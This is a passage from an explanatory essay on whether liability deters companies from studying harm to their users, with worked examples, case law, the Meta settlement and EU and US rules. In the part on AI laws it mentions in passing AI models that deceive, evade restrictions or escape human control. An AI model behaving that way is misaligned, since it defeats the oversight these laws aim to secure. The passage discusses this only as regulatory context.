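The calculation assumes that a company runs no extra legal risk by staying ignorant, which is doubtful because companies have a duty to test. It also assumes that fixing the problem is a complete defense to the penalty. A nervous executive might not count on that, because mock jurors in experiments have punished companies simply for having analysed a risk.

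Raising the penalty does not help, because any penalty above 10 already makes the fix cheaper than inaction. A penalty of 800 therefore has the same effect as one of 80, and the company never pays either. A penalty below about 6.7 doesn't stop the survey, but it is too small to make the company act on the results. No penalty of any size gets this company both to look and to fix what it finds. This is the strongest form of the case against knowledge-based liability, because it means courts can't solve the problem by being tougher on companies that knew.

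Small changes in the figures reverse the result, however. If the survey brought in more than 5 instead of 4, the company would run it despite the penalty. Much of what technology companies want to learn about their users, such as why they return or quit, has high commercial value, and the same survey may also reveal harm. The theory therefore predicts cuts mainly in research with no commercial use, such as a study designed only to measure eating disorders.

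The company would also go ahead if it put the chance of harm below 20 percent. The penalty thus mainly affects firms that already suspect a problem, whose research the public needs most.

### Why it matters who bears the harm

Whether the public loses anything important depends on how the 100 that the company pays compares with the total harm. If the total harm is also 100, the fix costs 60 and prevents only 50 of harm, so society is better off without it, and a court would be wrong to punish the company for leaving it out. Cancelling the survey would lose product insight worth 2, but it would not leave anyone exposed to a danger worth spending 60 to remove.

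Suppose instead that the streaks cause 200 of harm, that the company pays for half of it, and that the fix would cut the harm in half. Spending 60 would then prevent 100 of harm, so the fix is worth making. The company refuses only because half of the benefit goes to people it does not have to compensate. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would choose the fix without any penalty, since 60 + 100 is less than 200. The survey would then be worth 4 − 2 + 0.3 × (200 − 160) = +14 to the company. Adding the penalty would change nothing, because the company would already fix any harm it knew about.

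This is again Shavell's result for strict liability. That result follows from the basic principle in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) that a party who pays for all the harm it does will choose the right level of care. So when a fix is worth making, the penalty deters research only if the company pays for less than the full social harm.

Companies often don't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives two general reasons: victims may not sue, and the firm may not have enough money to pay them all. Lack of money hardly applies to Meta, but many of its victims may not sue, and causation is difficult to prove. A teenager who became somewhat more anxious because of an app, along with troubles at school and at home, will probably never bring a claim.

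The problem in this example comes from combining low compensation with a large extra penalty for knowing. If ordinary compensation were closer to the full harm, the company would have its own reasons to look and to act, so the example does not support lower damages in general.

### When a discovery brings in old claims

Ben-Shahar identified another way liability can discourage research, even when a firm pays in full for the harm it does from now on. He was thinking of Merck, which launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 after a study confirmed a risk to the heart. Thousands of people sued soon after the announcement. According to Ben-Shahar, nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it in 2001, although the label already carried a warning, and within a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits.

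A recall protects future customers, but past customers also learn from it that they may have a claim. Some of them would have had heart attacks without the product, and Ben-Shahar assumed that after a recall they would all sue and win. If a recall would cost too much, a company has no use for confirming an early suspicion that its product is dangerous.

The following example applies his formulas, again in millions of dollars. A drug has been selling steadily, and next year's sales are worth 30. There is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful. If it is, each year's users suffer heart attacks that cost 100, of which the drug causes 80. If the company doesn't recall the drug, it pays only for the 80. If it does, it pays the full 100 for every past year. A study that settled whether the drug is harmful would be worth 15 to society. To the company, it would be worth 9 after one year on the market,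 3 after two years and nothing after three, because by then the company would keep selling the drug even if it knew the drug was harmful.

The time limit makes this argument relevant to social media. Instagram launched in 2010, so a finding today could support claims from many years of past users. Still, Ben-Shahar's paper was a very preliminary draft, and his assumption that every past victim wins after a recall is extreme. A recall does not prove that the drug caused any particular heart attack, so a defendant can still contest causation.

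He proposed reducing liability after a recall, and suggested relying on a federal rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove that a product was defective. He was wary of punitive damages because courts would have to work out what the company had learned, when it learned it and how likely the harm then seemed. If companies feared that even an early recall would lead to punishment, they would delay recalls even longer. His proposal would help a company that acts on a discovery, but not one that wants to keep a slide out of court while it carries on as before.

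### Whether anyone would have used the research

Critics can reply that the public loses very little when such research stops. In the worked example, the company without a penalty ran the survey, found the harm and did nothing, so preventing the survey made no user less safe and lost only 2 in product insight. There is some evidence that companies disregard such research in practice. Platformer reported in 2021 that most of the Facebook researchers who had spoken out publicly said their superiors had largely blocked or ignored their work.

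The best answer is that other people might have acted on the findings. A regulator could order the fix. Doctors could ask patients with eating disorders about the app, and parents could turn off the streaks, with almost no effort. Courts could compensate people who would otherwise never have learned what had hurt them. Members of Congress acted on Facebook's leaked research, announcing an investigation within about a week of the first news stories about it.

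Take the version of the worked example in which the streaks do 200 of harm and there is no penalty for knowing, and suppose a bad result has an even chance of reaching a regulator who then orders the fix. The fix saves society a net 40 (100 of harm prevented, minus the cost of 60), so the chance of a fix adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 to the survey's value. With the 2 in product insight, the survey is worth 8 to society. The risk of having to make the fix lowers the company's own gain from 2 to 0.5, which is still enough for it to run the survey. If a penalty for knowing stopped the survey, society would lose that 8.

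Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning limits this answer too. The more likely a bad result is to get out, the less a company wants to do research that might produce one. In the example, the company cancels the survey once the chance that the regulator will learn of the harm and order the fix rises above two in three, even though there is no penalty. Outsiders can use private research only if it sometimes gets out and the company did not expect that to happen too often. After the leaks of 2021 and the trials of 2026, a social media company that commissions a study of harm to teenagers has to assume that plaintiffs' lawyers will eventually read it.

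## The view that ignorance is no defence and lawsuits bring harm to light

The app-maker in the worked example cancelled its survey because a company that never looked for harm paid nothing extra. Plaintiffs' lawyers, state attorneys general, whistleblowers and some legal scholars think a real company would be unwise to count on that. They argue that courts already hold companies responsible for dangers they should have found, and that juries get angry when a company hides or ignores its research.

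### The duty to find out

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969, mostly in Texas. He and his workmates believed the dust dissolved in their lungs. He died of mesothelioma and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and his widow took over his case against the manufacturers, none of which had ever tested how its product affected insulation workers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law and upheld the verdict against six of them.

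The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant at least keeping up with published science. A manufacturer also had to test its product, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and couldn't wait for others to warn of a danger. The companies objected that they had no independent duty to test, but the court said the duty was well established. A model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts sets a similar standard, under which a manufacturer should keep up with scientific advances.

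The widow could probably have won without the duty to test. One witness said there were "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects before 1935, and an expert for the defense agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. We therefore can't learn from this case what happens when only the company's own tests could have revealed the danger. The jury also found that none of the companies had been grossly negligent, so they had to pay compensation but no extra penalty for failing to investigate the danger.

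Many courts now follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of product law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted its approach the same year in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* Under this rule, a maker must warn of risks that reasonable testing before the sale would have revealed, but not of risks that it could not reasonably have foreseen or could not have discovered through such testing.

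Florence Vassallo had silicone breast implants made by Heyer-Schulte in 1976, and one of them ruptured. That year alone, the company received 129 complaints of ruptures. It had done few animal studies of its implants and no clinical ones. The gel passed toxicity tests lasting seven and thirty days but failed a ninety-day test. The company went on using the gel, and there is no sign in the record that it ever repeated the ninety-day test. The court upheld the negligence verdict against the company. But the trial judge had found that its breach of the state's consumer-protection law was not knowing or wilful, so here too the company paid no extra penalty.

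Some courts have been specific about how much testing is enough. According to *Avoiding product liability claims*, a guide to the case law, one federal appeals court held International Harvester liable for doing only a "visible inspection and spot check". *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) notes that the California Court of Appeal has interpreted state-of-the-art testing to include follow-up studies after customers complained of toxic shock syndrome from tampons. By that reasoning, the app-maker would have to investigate if parents wrote to it about streaks and skipped meals.

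Refusing to test can also leave evidence. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand in which a manager testified that testing additional safety features would have been a "complete waste of time". The court concluded that the company had not done enough to reduce the risks.

### Willful blindness

Punitive damages in California depend on what the company's decision-makers were actually aware of, so a failure to test is not enough by itself. Plaintiffs can try to establish awareness by arguing willful blindness, a criminal-law doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it.

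The leading civil case is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to supply fryers to an American firm, so it bought one made by a competitor, SEB, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It chose a fryer made for a foreign market, which carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he failed to find SEB's. The justices held by eight votes to one that Pentalpha should be treated as if it had known about the patent.

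Under the Supreme Court's test, a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, is not enough.

The app-maker would probably escape under this test. It put the chance of hidden harm at 30 percent, which looks more like recklessness than belief in a high probability. Never commissioning a survey may not count as a deliberate action either, although stopping one after seeing alarming early results probably would. An executive's email explaining the reason would strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

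The doctrine's reach is also uncertain. The fryer case was about the knowledge that one federal patent statute requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Supreme Court had never before applied willful blindness in a civil patent case, and suggested that the new standard might extend to federal crimes that require knowledge. The decision does not bind a state court deciding what counts as malice under state law. Such a court could borrow the reasoning or agree with the one dissenter, Justice Kennedy, who argued that willful blindness is no substitute for knowledge.

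### What companies do with their findings

Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked Facebook's research in 2021, objects mainly to what the company did with its knowledge. In NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026), she said Meta had compared different ways of building its product and repeatedly chosen profit over safety. State attorneys general made a similar complaint in the case Meta settled in August. Meta says teenagers' mental health is complex and "cannot be linked to a single app".

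People who hold this view also value lawsuits for the information they make public. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm to Minors* (2026) describes a comparison between internal documents released in US litigation and the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish under European Union law. In 2023, Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22 percent of those recommendations led to a follow request. Other internal data showed that often fewer than 2 percent of minors used safety tools such as screen-time limits. The institute says the companies' public statements leave out most information of this kind.

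American lawyers obtained facts that European reporting rules had not revealed, but only because Meta had collected the figures. If companies respond to the trials by measuring less, later lawsuits will uncover fewer facts.

Some corporate lawyers have drawn the opposite lesson from the verdicts. "You should have metrics if you have a safety program," Amy Mushahwar, a partner at Lowenstein Sandler, said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026). She expected companies to make sure they understood their platforms now. But she was speaking two days after the Los Angeles verdict, so this was advice and a prediction, and other lawyers may be advising their clients differently.

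Her advice makes sense if research helps a company that uses it well, and the law gives some support for that. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that evidence of what science could have revealed at the time is relevant to a manufacturer's defence against a strict-liability claim for failure to warn. A company can use a good testing programme to argue that nobody could have known of the danger. Sharing findings can also help a company avoid punitive damages, as in *Echeverria*.

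Some courts go further and treat state-of-the-art research as a complete defence, but Wagner calls the rewards for testing "at best, unreliable". Plaintiffs usually choose where to sue and can avoid states that recognise the defence, and a jury may decide that even an ambitious programme fell slightly short.

The most useful example of testing that helped a defendant is Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that some parents blamed for birth defects. The law professor Pierce (1998) recounts in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* that the drug's maker, Merrell Dow, did all the tests the FDA required before approval and commissioned extensive further studies when people raised concerns. The many studies of the drug produced no credible evidence that it caused the defects. Because so much research on humans was available, a federal appeals court in Washington refused in 1988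 to consider the plaintiffs' animal studies. Other courts held the company liable despite the research.

Those studies were reassuring, so we can learn little from them about how juries treat a company that finds a real danger and promptly fixes it. Such cases may be hard to find because a company that acts quickly leaves fewer injured people to sue it.

### If ignorance is sometimes punished

In the worked example, a company that found the harm and left it alone faced a penalty of $80 million, while one that never looked faced no penalty. If the streaks turn out to be harmful, and there is a 25 percent chance that a court treats ignorance as just as blameworthy as knowledge, a company that never looked should expect to pay 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 120 million dollars. That is $10 million more than it would pay if it looked and fixed the problem.

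| If the streaks are harmful, the company expects to pay | Ignorance never punished | Ignorance punished one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| It never looked | 100 | 120 |
| It knows and leaves them | 180 | 180 |
| It knows and fixes them | 110 | 110 |
| **Value of the survey to the company** | **−1** | **+5** |

The survey is now worth 4 − 2 + 0.3 × (120 − 110) = +5, so the company runs it. If it finds harm, it fixes the streaks, because 110 is less than 180. The company runs the survey whenever the chance that a court punishes ignorance is above about 4 percent.

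Larger penalties also become useful again. Raising the penalty from 80 to 800, which made no difference when ignorance was completely safe, would now lower the break-even chance to about 0.4 percent. So the argument that courts can't solve the problem by being tougher on companies that knew holds only if staying ignorant carries almost no risk.

The break-even point is low partly because the penalty is large. If the penalty were 20 instead of 80, the break-even chance of punishment for ignorance would be about 17 percent. The break-even point would also rise, to about 14 percent, if a company that fixed the streaks still faced a 10 percent chance of the full penalty of 80.

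Nobody knows the real chance. The K.G.M. verdict suggests it might be well above 4 percent, since the jury awarded punitive damages against YouTube even though the plaintiff's lawyers listed no YouTube study of harm among their key evidence. But the jurors may have been reacting to YouTube's business documents rather than to a failure to do research. In *Borel* and *Vassallo*, companies that had done too little testing paid only compensatory damages.

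### Proving what a study would have found

Lawyers who defend companies reply that there is no separate duty to test. Bexis (2007), who writes for a blog on drug and medical-device cases, argues that the older decisions used loose language and were really about defective designs, manufacturing faults or inadequate warnings. In a 2003 case against Philip Morris, a Pennsylvania appeals court held that negligent failure to test "is not a viable cause of action" (Bexis, 2010). Yeary (2023) found that judges disagree about whether people can sue for failure to test alone, even in Texas, whose law the court applied in Borel's case.

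A plaintiff can usually make the same point as part of another claim, so this matters less than it may seem. The parents in the invented case could argue that the app-maker should have warned them, and that it would have known what to warn them about if it had done a reasonable survey. But they would also have to connect the missing warning to their daughter's illness. In the case Yeary describes, the plaintiff had not connected the warnings to her injuries, and her complaint about testing failed for the same reason.

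Proving that connection is especially hard when nobody has done the research. Borel's widow could rely on other people's studies. A 1965 survey of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and lung abnormalities in more than 90 percent of those with over forty years' experience. The parents may have nothing comparable, because outside researchers can't see who kept a streak or what the app showed them. The guide to testing cases says it is unclear whether plaintiffs must prove that an alternative test existed. If they must, they have to describe a study the company never designed and persuade a jury that it would have found harm.

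Wagner's 1997 article centres on this problem. Courts require the victim of a toxic product to present scientific evidence that the product can cause the kind of illness she has. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to produce that evidence. If it does no research, the victim probably has no case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it does research and finds a danger, the victim's lawyers can use the findings as evidence. Wagner wrote that more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research, and she partly blamed liability law.

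She also criticised Shavell's conclusion that strict liability leads firms to do the right amount of research. In her view, he wrongly assumed that victims could get the information elsewhere. If they can't, a company that stays ignorant doesn't pay for all the harm it causes, even under strict liability.

The worked example also assumes that the families' chances do not depend on whether the company ran its survey. Suppose instead that causation is harder to prove without the survey, and the company's expected payment falls by a fifth, from 120 to 96. The survey is then worth 4 − 2 + 0.3 × (96 − 110) = −2.2, and the company cancels it again. A fall of about 14 percent is enough for the company to cancel. If the fall were more than about 43 percent, it would cancel even if courts punished ignorance every time.

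The case against strategic ignorance is therefore strongest where outsiders can establish the harm themselves. Rare injuries that appear soon after exposure are easier to trace to a product. The classic example is thalidomide, a drug that caused unusual limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960. Anxiety and eating disorders are common among teenagers and have many causes, so a company that declines to study them may make it much harder for plaintiffs to prove that its product caused harm.

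### Making untested products the company's problem

Wagner and another law professor, Margaret Berger, concluded that courts should stop requiring victims to prove causation when the company had not done its research. Berger made her proposal in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). As Pierce summarises it, the victim would have to show that she was exposed to the product, that she had an injury it might have caused, and that the company had negligently failed to test it or to warn people. The company could then avoid liability only by proving that its product could not have caused the injury or that something else had. Berger trusted juries to decide how much testing was enough. She also wanted to make managers, directors and shareholders personally liable, without limit, to give them a reason to find out about their products.

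Wagner's version is more cautious. She distinguishes gaps in knowledge that a company could have filled from those that no practical study can fill. For instance, to be 95 percent confident that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to expose three million animals and compare them with three million others, which she does not expect companies to do. Under her proposal, government agencies would publish lists of minimum and state-of-the-art tests. A company that had skipped the minimum tests would have to prove its product harmless. If it had done only the minimum, victims would have to prove causation in the usual way. If it had also completed the state-of-the-art tests and found its product safe, victims could not sue.

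Pierce agreed with much of Wagner's diagnosis but thought that both proposals would do more harm than good. He imagined a man with cancer who had drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both drinks contain substances that cause cancer in rodents. Under either proposal, the man could sue the companies that sold the drinks. The companies could not prove that their products were harmless and would struggle to show that they had tested them enough. He could also sue thousands of other companies, because similar substances occur in bread, apples and lettuce. Pierce calculated that testing every untested synthetic chemical as thoroughly as a new drug would cost almost $9 trillion, about as much as the US economy produced in a year.

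That figure assumes the most demanding standard a court might choose. Wagner's minimum list might contain only a quick test on Salmonella bacteria. That test cost less than $10,000 per chemical, so running it on the same chemicals would cost less than $400 million. Pierce accepted that this test was worth its cost, and he called her lists "a promising start".

His objection to Berger is harder to answer. She would have held Merrell Dow liable for Bendectin because the company "gambled with people's lives", although it had met the FDA's requirements and later research found no credible evidence that the drug caused harm. If a jury can punish that company for testing too little, few companies can be confident that they have tested enough. Schachtman Law's *Cancel Causation* (2021), a hostile commentary, accuses Berger of opposing judges' efforts to make expert testimony on causation more scientific.

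Wagner's plan could also bring back the problem she wanted to solve. About half of the substances scientists had tested caused cancer in animals, so Pierce estimated that some 20,000 untested chemicals probably would too. A company whose chemical failed the Salmonella test would have met Wagner's minimum, and victims would in theory still have to prove causation. But Pierce expected jurors to be angry with a company that saw a bad result and stopped testing, and to find against it on weak evidence. Companies would then have good reason to run the cheap test, but a bad result could still hurt them in court.

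Courts have not followed either proposal. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases*, which defends the traditional rules, describes a broad consensus that victims must prove the substance can cause their kind of injury. In an article on the same incentives, Wagner (2004) added that firms spend money on discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. Wagner (2022) returned to the problem in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, which builds on an idea of the law professor Alexandra Lahav and proposes using liability to make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

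Wagner's lists would be harder to write for apps than for chemicals, because there is no cheap standard test for whether a feature encourages eating disorders. Someone would have to decide what a company must measure, and Wagner doubted that courts could do this without help from expert agencies. Bernstein (1997), in *Formed by Thalidomide*, also thought that courts demanded too much proof of causation, but she called mass lawsuits a "false cure" and wanted strict regulation and more social insurance. Thalidomide injured few children in the United States (17 well-documented cases) because the FDA had refused to approve it.

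## The view that research should not be left to the company's choice

Wagner and Bernstein both eventually turned to regulators for what courts had failed to provide. Many of Meta's critics now do the same. They argue that as long as a company can choose whether to study the harm its product does, outsiders will have reason to doubt its efforts, whatever the courts do. They want the law to require this research, make the company publish it, or let other people do it.

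Testimony at the states' trial against Meta in Oakland gave supporters of this view new evidence. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram from 2022 to 2023, noticed that only 0.165 percent of teenagers had turned on a feature that reminded them to take breaks. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits. This is one former employee's account, and the case settled before a jury could weigh it. If he is right, the threat of lawsuits gave Meta a reason to have a well-being team without giving it a reason to find out whether the team's work helped anyone.

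### How each device changes the company's choice

In the worked example, the penalty for knowing made the survey worth −$1 million to the app-maker, so it cancelled the survey. A law that required the survey, with a fine of more than $1 million for skipping it, would reverse that decision. The public would gain far more than the company lost. In the version where the streaks do $200 million of harm and the company pays for half, an honest survey is worth $14 million to society, made up of $2 million in product insight and a 30% chance of a fix that saves a net $40 million.

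However, the company would still decide how to do the survey. Suppose the streaks raise the share of teenagers who skip meals from 6 to 9 percent, and the company tests this by randomly giving some teenagers a version of the app without streaks. With 2,000 teenagers in each group, the test has about a 95 percent chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. With 200 in each group, the chance is about 21 percent.

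If the small study costs as much and the company learns as much about its customers from it, the study is worth about 4 − 2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (100 − 110) = +1.4 to the company, which would run it even if no law required it. Its value to society is only 2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 4.4. So a duty to do research achieves little unless someone other than the company designs the study or checks the design.

Polinsky and Shavell showed that a duty to publish can backfire on its own, because a company that must reveal bad results may do less research. If the company must also do the study, it can't avoid disclosure by not looking, and parents, doctors and regulators can act on findings that the company would have ignored. The talc cases suggest that publication may also protect the company from punitive damages.

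Outside access reduces what a company gains by not looking. If independent researchers find that the streaks are harmful, the company must fix them or face the penalty, even if it never ran a survey. Let *q* be the chance that they find existing harm. A company that doesn't look should expect to pay 100 + 10*q* if the streaks are harmful, so its own survey is worth 4 − 2 + 0.3 × (100 + 10*q* − 110) = 3*q* − 1. If *q* is above one in three, the company is better off running the survey itself. Outside access could therefore lead companies to resume internal research without anyone ordering it, but only if outsiders get data good enough to find the harm.

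### The foundation and the auditor in Meta's settlement

On the day it settled with the states, Meta (2026) announced that the agreement would establish "an independent social media research foundation". Meta said it would share consenting users' data with the foundation for research into teenagers' well-being. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* reported the plan as part of the deal.

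Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, wrote that they found no mention in the settlement of the foundation as an obligation. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute told Hendrix (2026) that she had "searched far and wide" for it without success. The California Attorney General's announcement describes the auditor but does not mention the foundation. Unless another document binds Meta, the states may have no way to enforce this promise.

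Meta's announcement also leaves open who will run the foundation, who will choose its projects and whether researchers will need Meta's permission to publish. A large collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election shows why these details matter. The communication scholar Michael Wagner, who observed the project, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff had so much influence over what the academics could ask and see.

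According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree with Meta on who becomes the auditor. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack call this the first time that someone other than the company will choose a person to examine Meta's product design, but Meta can veto any candidate. The auditor may see raw data, internal documents and communications, question staff, and report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

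It is less clear whether the auditor will study harm. The Illinois Attorney General promised an evaluation of the "implementation and efficacy" of the new protections, and the Rhode Island Attorney General said the states would assess both as well. But the lawyer Matthew Lawrence, another of Hendrix's guests, read the terms as a check on whether Meta does what it promised, with nobody watching for compulsive use. An auditor of that kind could have approved Instagram's break reminders when almost no teenagers used them. (Under the settlement, the reminders will be on by default.)

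Cooper thought the settlement left room for better measures, such as asking teenagers whether they sleep and concentrate more easily than before. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* notes that the auditor will set or approve the measures, which shifts control away from Meta.

Meta also agreed to keep evaluating how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences on its apps. This commitment comes closest to a duty to study users, but it relies on Meta's own definitions. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack point out that the settlement defines harmful experiences as behaviour that breaks Meta's Community Standards. That definition would not cover a girl who feels worse about her body after watching hours of fitness videos that the standards allow.

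The public will see only part of the auditor's work. Each yearly report will have a public summary, from which Meta may exclude material it considers "nonpublic, proprietary, or Confidential". Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, as saying that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Parents will probably learn whether Meta met its obligations but may not learn much about how the apps affect their children.

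Cooper expected the states' committee and the auditor to work out a plan in the first 90 days. If those days began with the judge's approval in late August, they ended in late November. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the auditor had started work or that the foundation had opened.

At least one state has begun its own research. In October, New Jersey gave Rutgers University $500,000 for a centre on social media and teenagers, according to New Jersey Monitor's *How does social media affect New Jersey teens?* (2026). More than two dozen teams of high school students are answering questions about how they use social media and when it makes them feel worse. The centre will release findings as they come in and detailed recommendations within a year.

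Meta has no say over this research, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Rutgers will receive data from any platform. The researchers can ask teenagers how they feel after using Instagram, but can't easily check what it showed them. The budget is also small. New Jersey expects at least $575 million from the settlement, more than a thousand times the grant.

### Duties already in law

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than the settlement. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks of their services every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Each platform must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish reports on the assessment and the audit, though it may remove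 confidential information.

The act thus comes close to requiring user-harm research, meaning research on how a product affects its users, such as its effects on mood, dependence or self-harm. But it does not prescribe any particular study, so a platform can base its assessment on published papers and its own judgement, and decide whether to run a new survey or experiment.

Outside researchers can fill some of that gap. Since October 29, 2025, they have been able to apply for internal platform data through the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which for Meta is Ireland. The regulator decides whether they are qualified and independent of commercial interests. The platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but it does not choose the researchers or their questions. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. In December 2025, the European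 Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who tried to use a separate, older right of access to public data.

AI developers have different duties under the EU AI Act. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include harm to public health, but the voluntary code of practice that many developers follow singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

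Most of the required work is therefore model-behaviour research, which tests whether an AI model does things like deceive, evade restrictions or give dangerous help. A developer can do all of it without studying whether people who confide in its chatbot every night become lonelier. The act does count a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The developer must report such an incident once it knows of one, but that duty does not require it to look for a pattern among millions of users.

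California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is narrower still. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons or a model that escapes control. Harm that builds up across separate cases, such as a chatbot worsening the eating disorders of 10,000 teenagers, would not qualify.

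New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law after amendments in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Does it require user-harm research? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
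| EU Digital Services Act | In force, with access to internal data since October 2025 | Partly: platforms must assess harm to minors and well-being, but need not run new studies | Risk and audit reports without confidential parts; outside researchers' results |
| EU AI Act (most powerful models) | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Not expressly; mostly tests for severe risks | Little, since most reports go to the Commission |
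| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | The developer's framework and summaries of its tests |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | Much the same as in California |

SB 243, a less prominent California law, is more relevant here. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, and to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. A company that has to count these referrals can no longer claim it didn't know it had suicidal users, though the count alone can't show whether a chatbot made anyone suicidal or only talked to people who already were.

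### Weak studies and guarded reports

A company that dislikes a required study can choose a small sample, a short trial or a question unlikely to produce a worrying answer. The silicone gel in Florence Vassallo's implants failed only the longest of its toxicity tests, so a legally required month of testing would have missed the problem. The states' complaint against Meta, as Platformer quotes it, described researchers "taking pains to avoid uncovering Instagram's under-13 users through their studies". That claim never reached a verdict, but it illustrates how a company could run many studies and still avoid finding an unwelcome fact.

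SB 53 has this weakness because each developer writes the framework it must follow. Supporters of required research would reply that someone else should choose the methods. Wagner's lists of minimum tests were one attempt to do this, and the auditor's power over measures in the Meta settlement is another. But using such power well takes expertise. Lawrence cited 1994 advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. It said government should rely on industry to regulate itself only where the agency has the expertise to audit the results. Lawrence doubted that a committee of six attorney general offices would have enough staff. Cooper contrasted the committee with the European Commission, which has teams that do only this work.

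Yet Europe's experience is also the best evidence against relying on required reports, because Meta and TikTok left so much out of theirs. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared those reports with documents from American lawsuits and identified another omission, an internal Meta figure showing that less than 1 percent of young US users were enrolled in parental supervision.

Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, though the comparison can't show whether Meta and TikTok were worried about plaintiffs, regulators or the press. Plaintiffs can use a required report in court much as they use a voluntary one, so a sensible company will have its lawyers review every sentence. Lawmakers could bar the use of such reports in lawsuits, as Congress did in 2005 for many of the safety reports that hospitals share with patient-safety organisations, but injured people would then lose evidence.

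Supporters can answer that a required study at least removes a company's easiest response to legal risk, which is not to look. Complying also gives companies an argument in court. Lawrence expects Meta to tell future courts that it met its duties under the settlement and should not have to do more. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, though seldom as a complete defence. If the rules require too little, this could leave injured users worse off than before.

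Outside access avoids the problem of guarded reports because the company does not write up the results, but the company still supplies the data. The New York Times reported in September 2021 that Facebook had given academics a data set that left out about half of its US users, apparently by mistake, and that some of the academics had been working with it for months. An auditor with access to the raw data could catch such errors if the job included checking what researchers receive. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) calls for outsiders to also examine the systems that decide which users are children, since most of the new protections depend on those systems.

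### Who agrees to take part

Meta plans to give the foundation data only from users who consent, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10 percent of teenage users are struggling with an app. If one in ten of them agrees to share data, compared with three in ten of everyone else, only 3.6 percent of the sample will be struggling. The sample could also overstate the share who are struggling, if the parents of unhappy teenagers are especially keen to help. A large sample doesn't correct either error, and Meta could criticise an unfavourable result by arguing that the volunteers were unusual.

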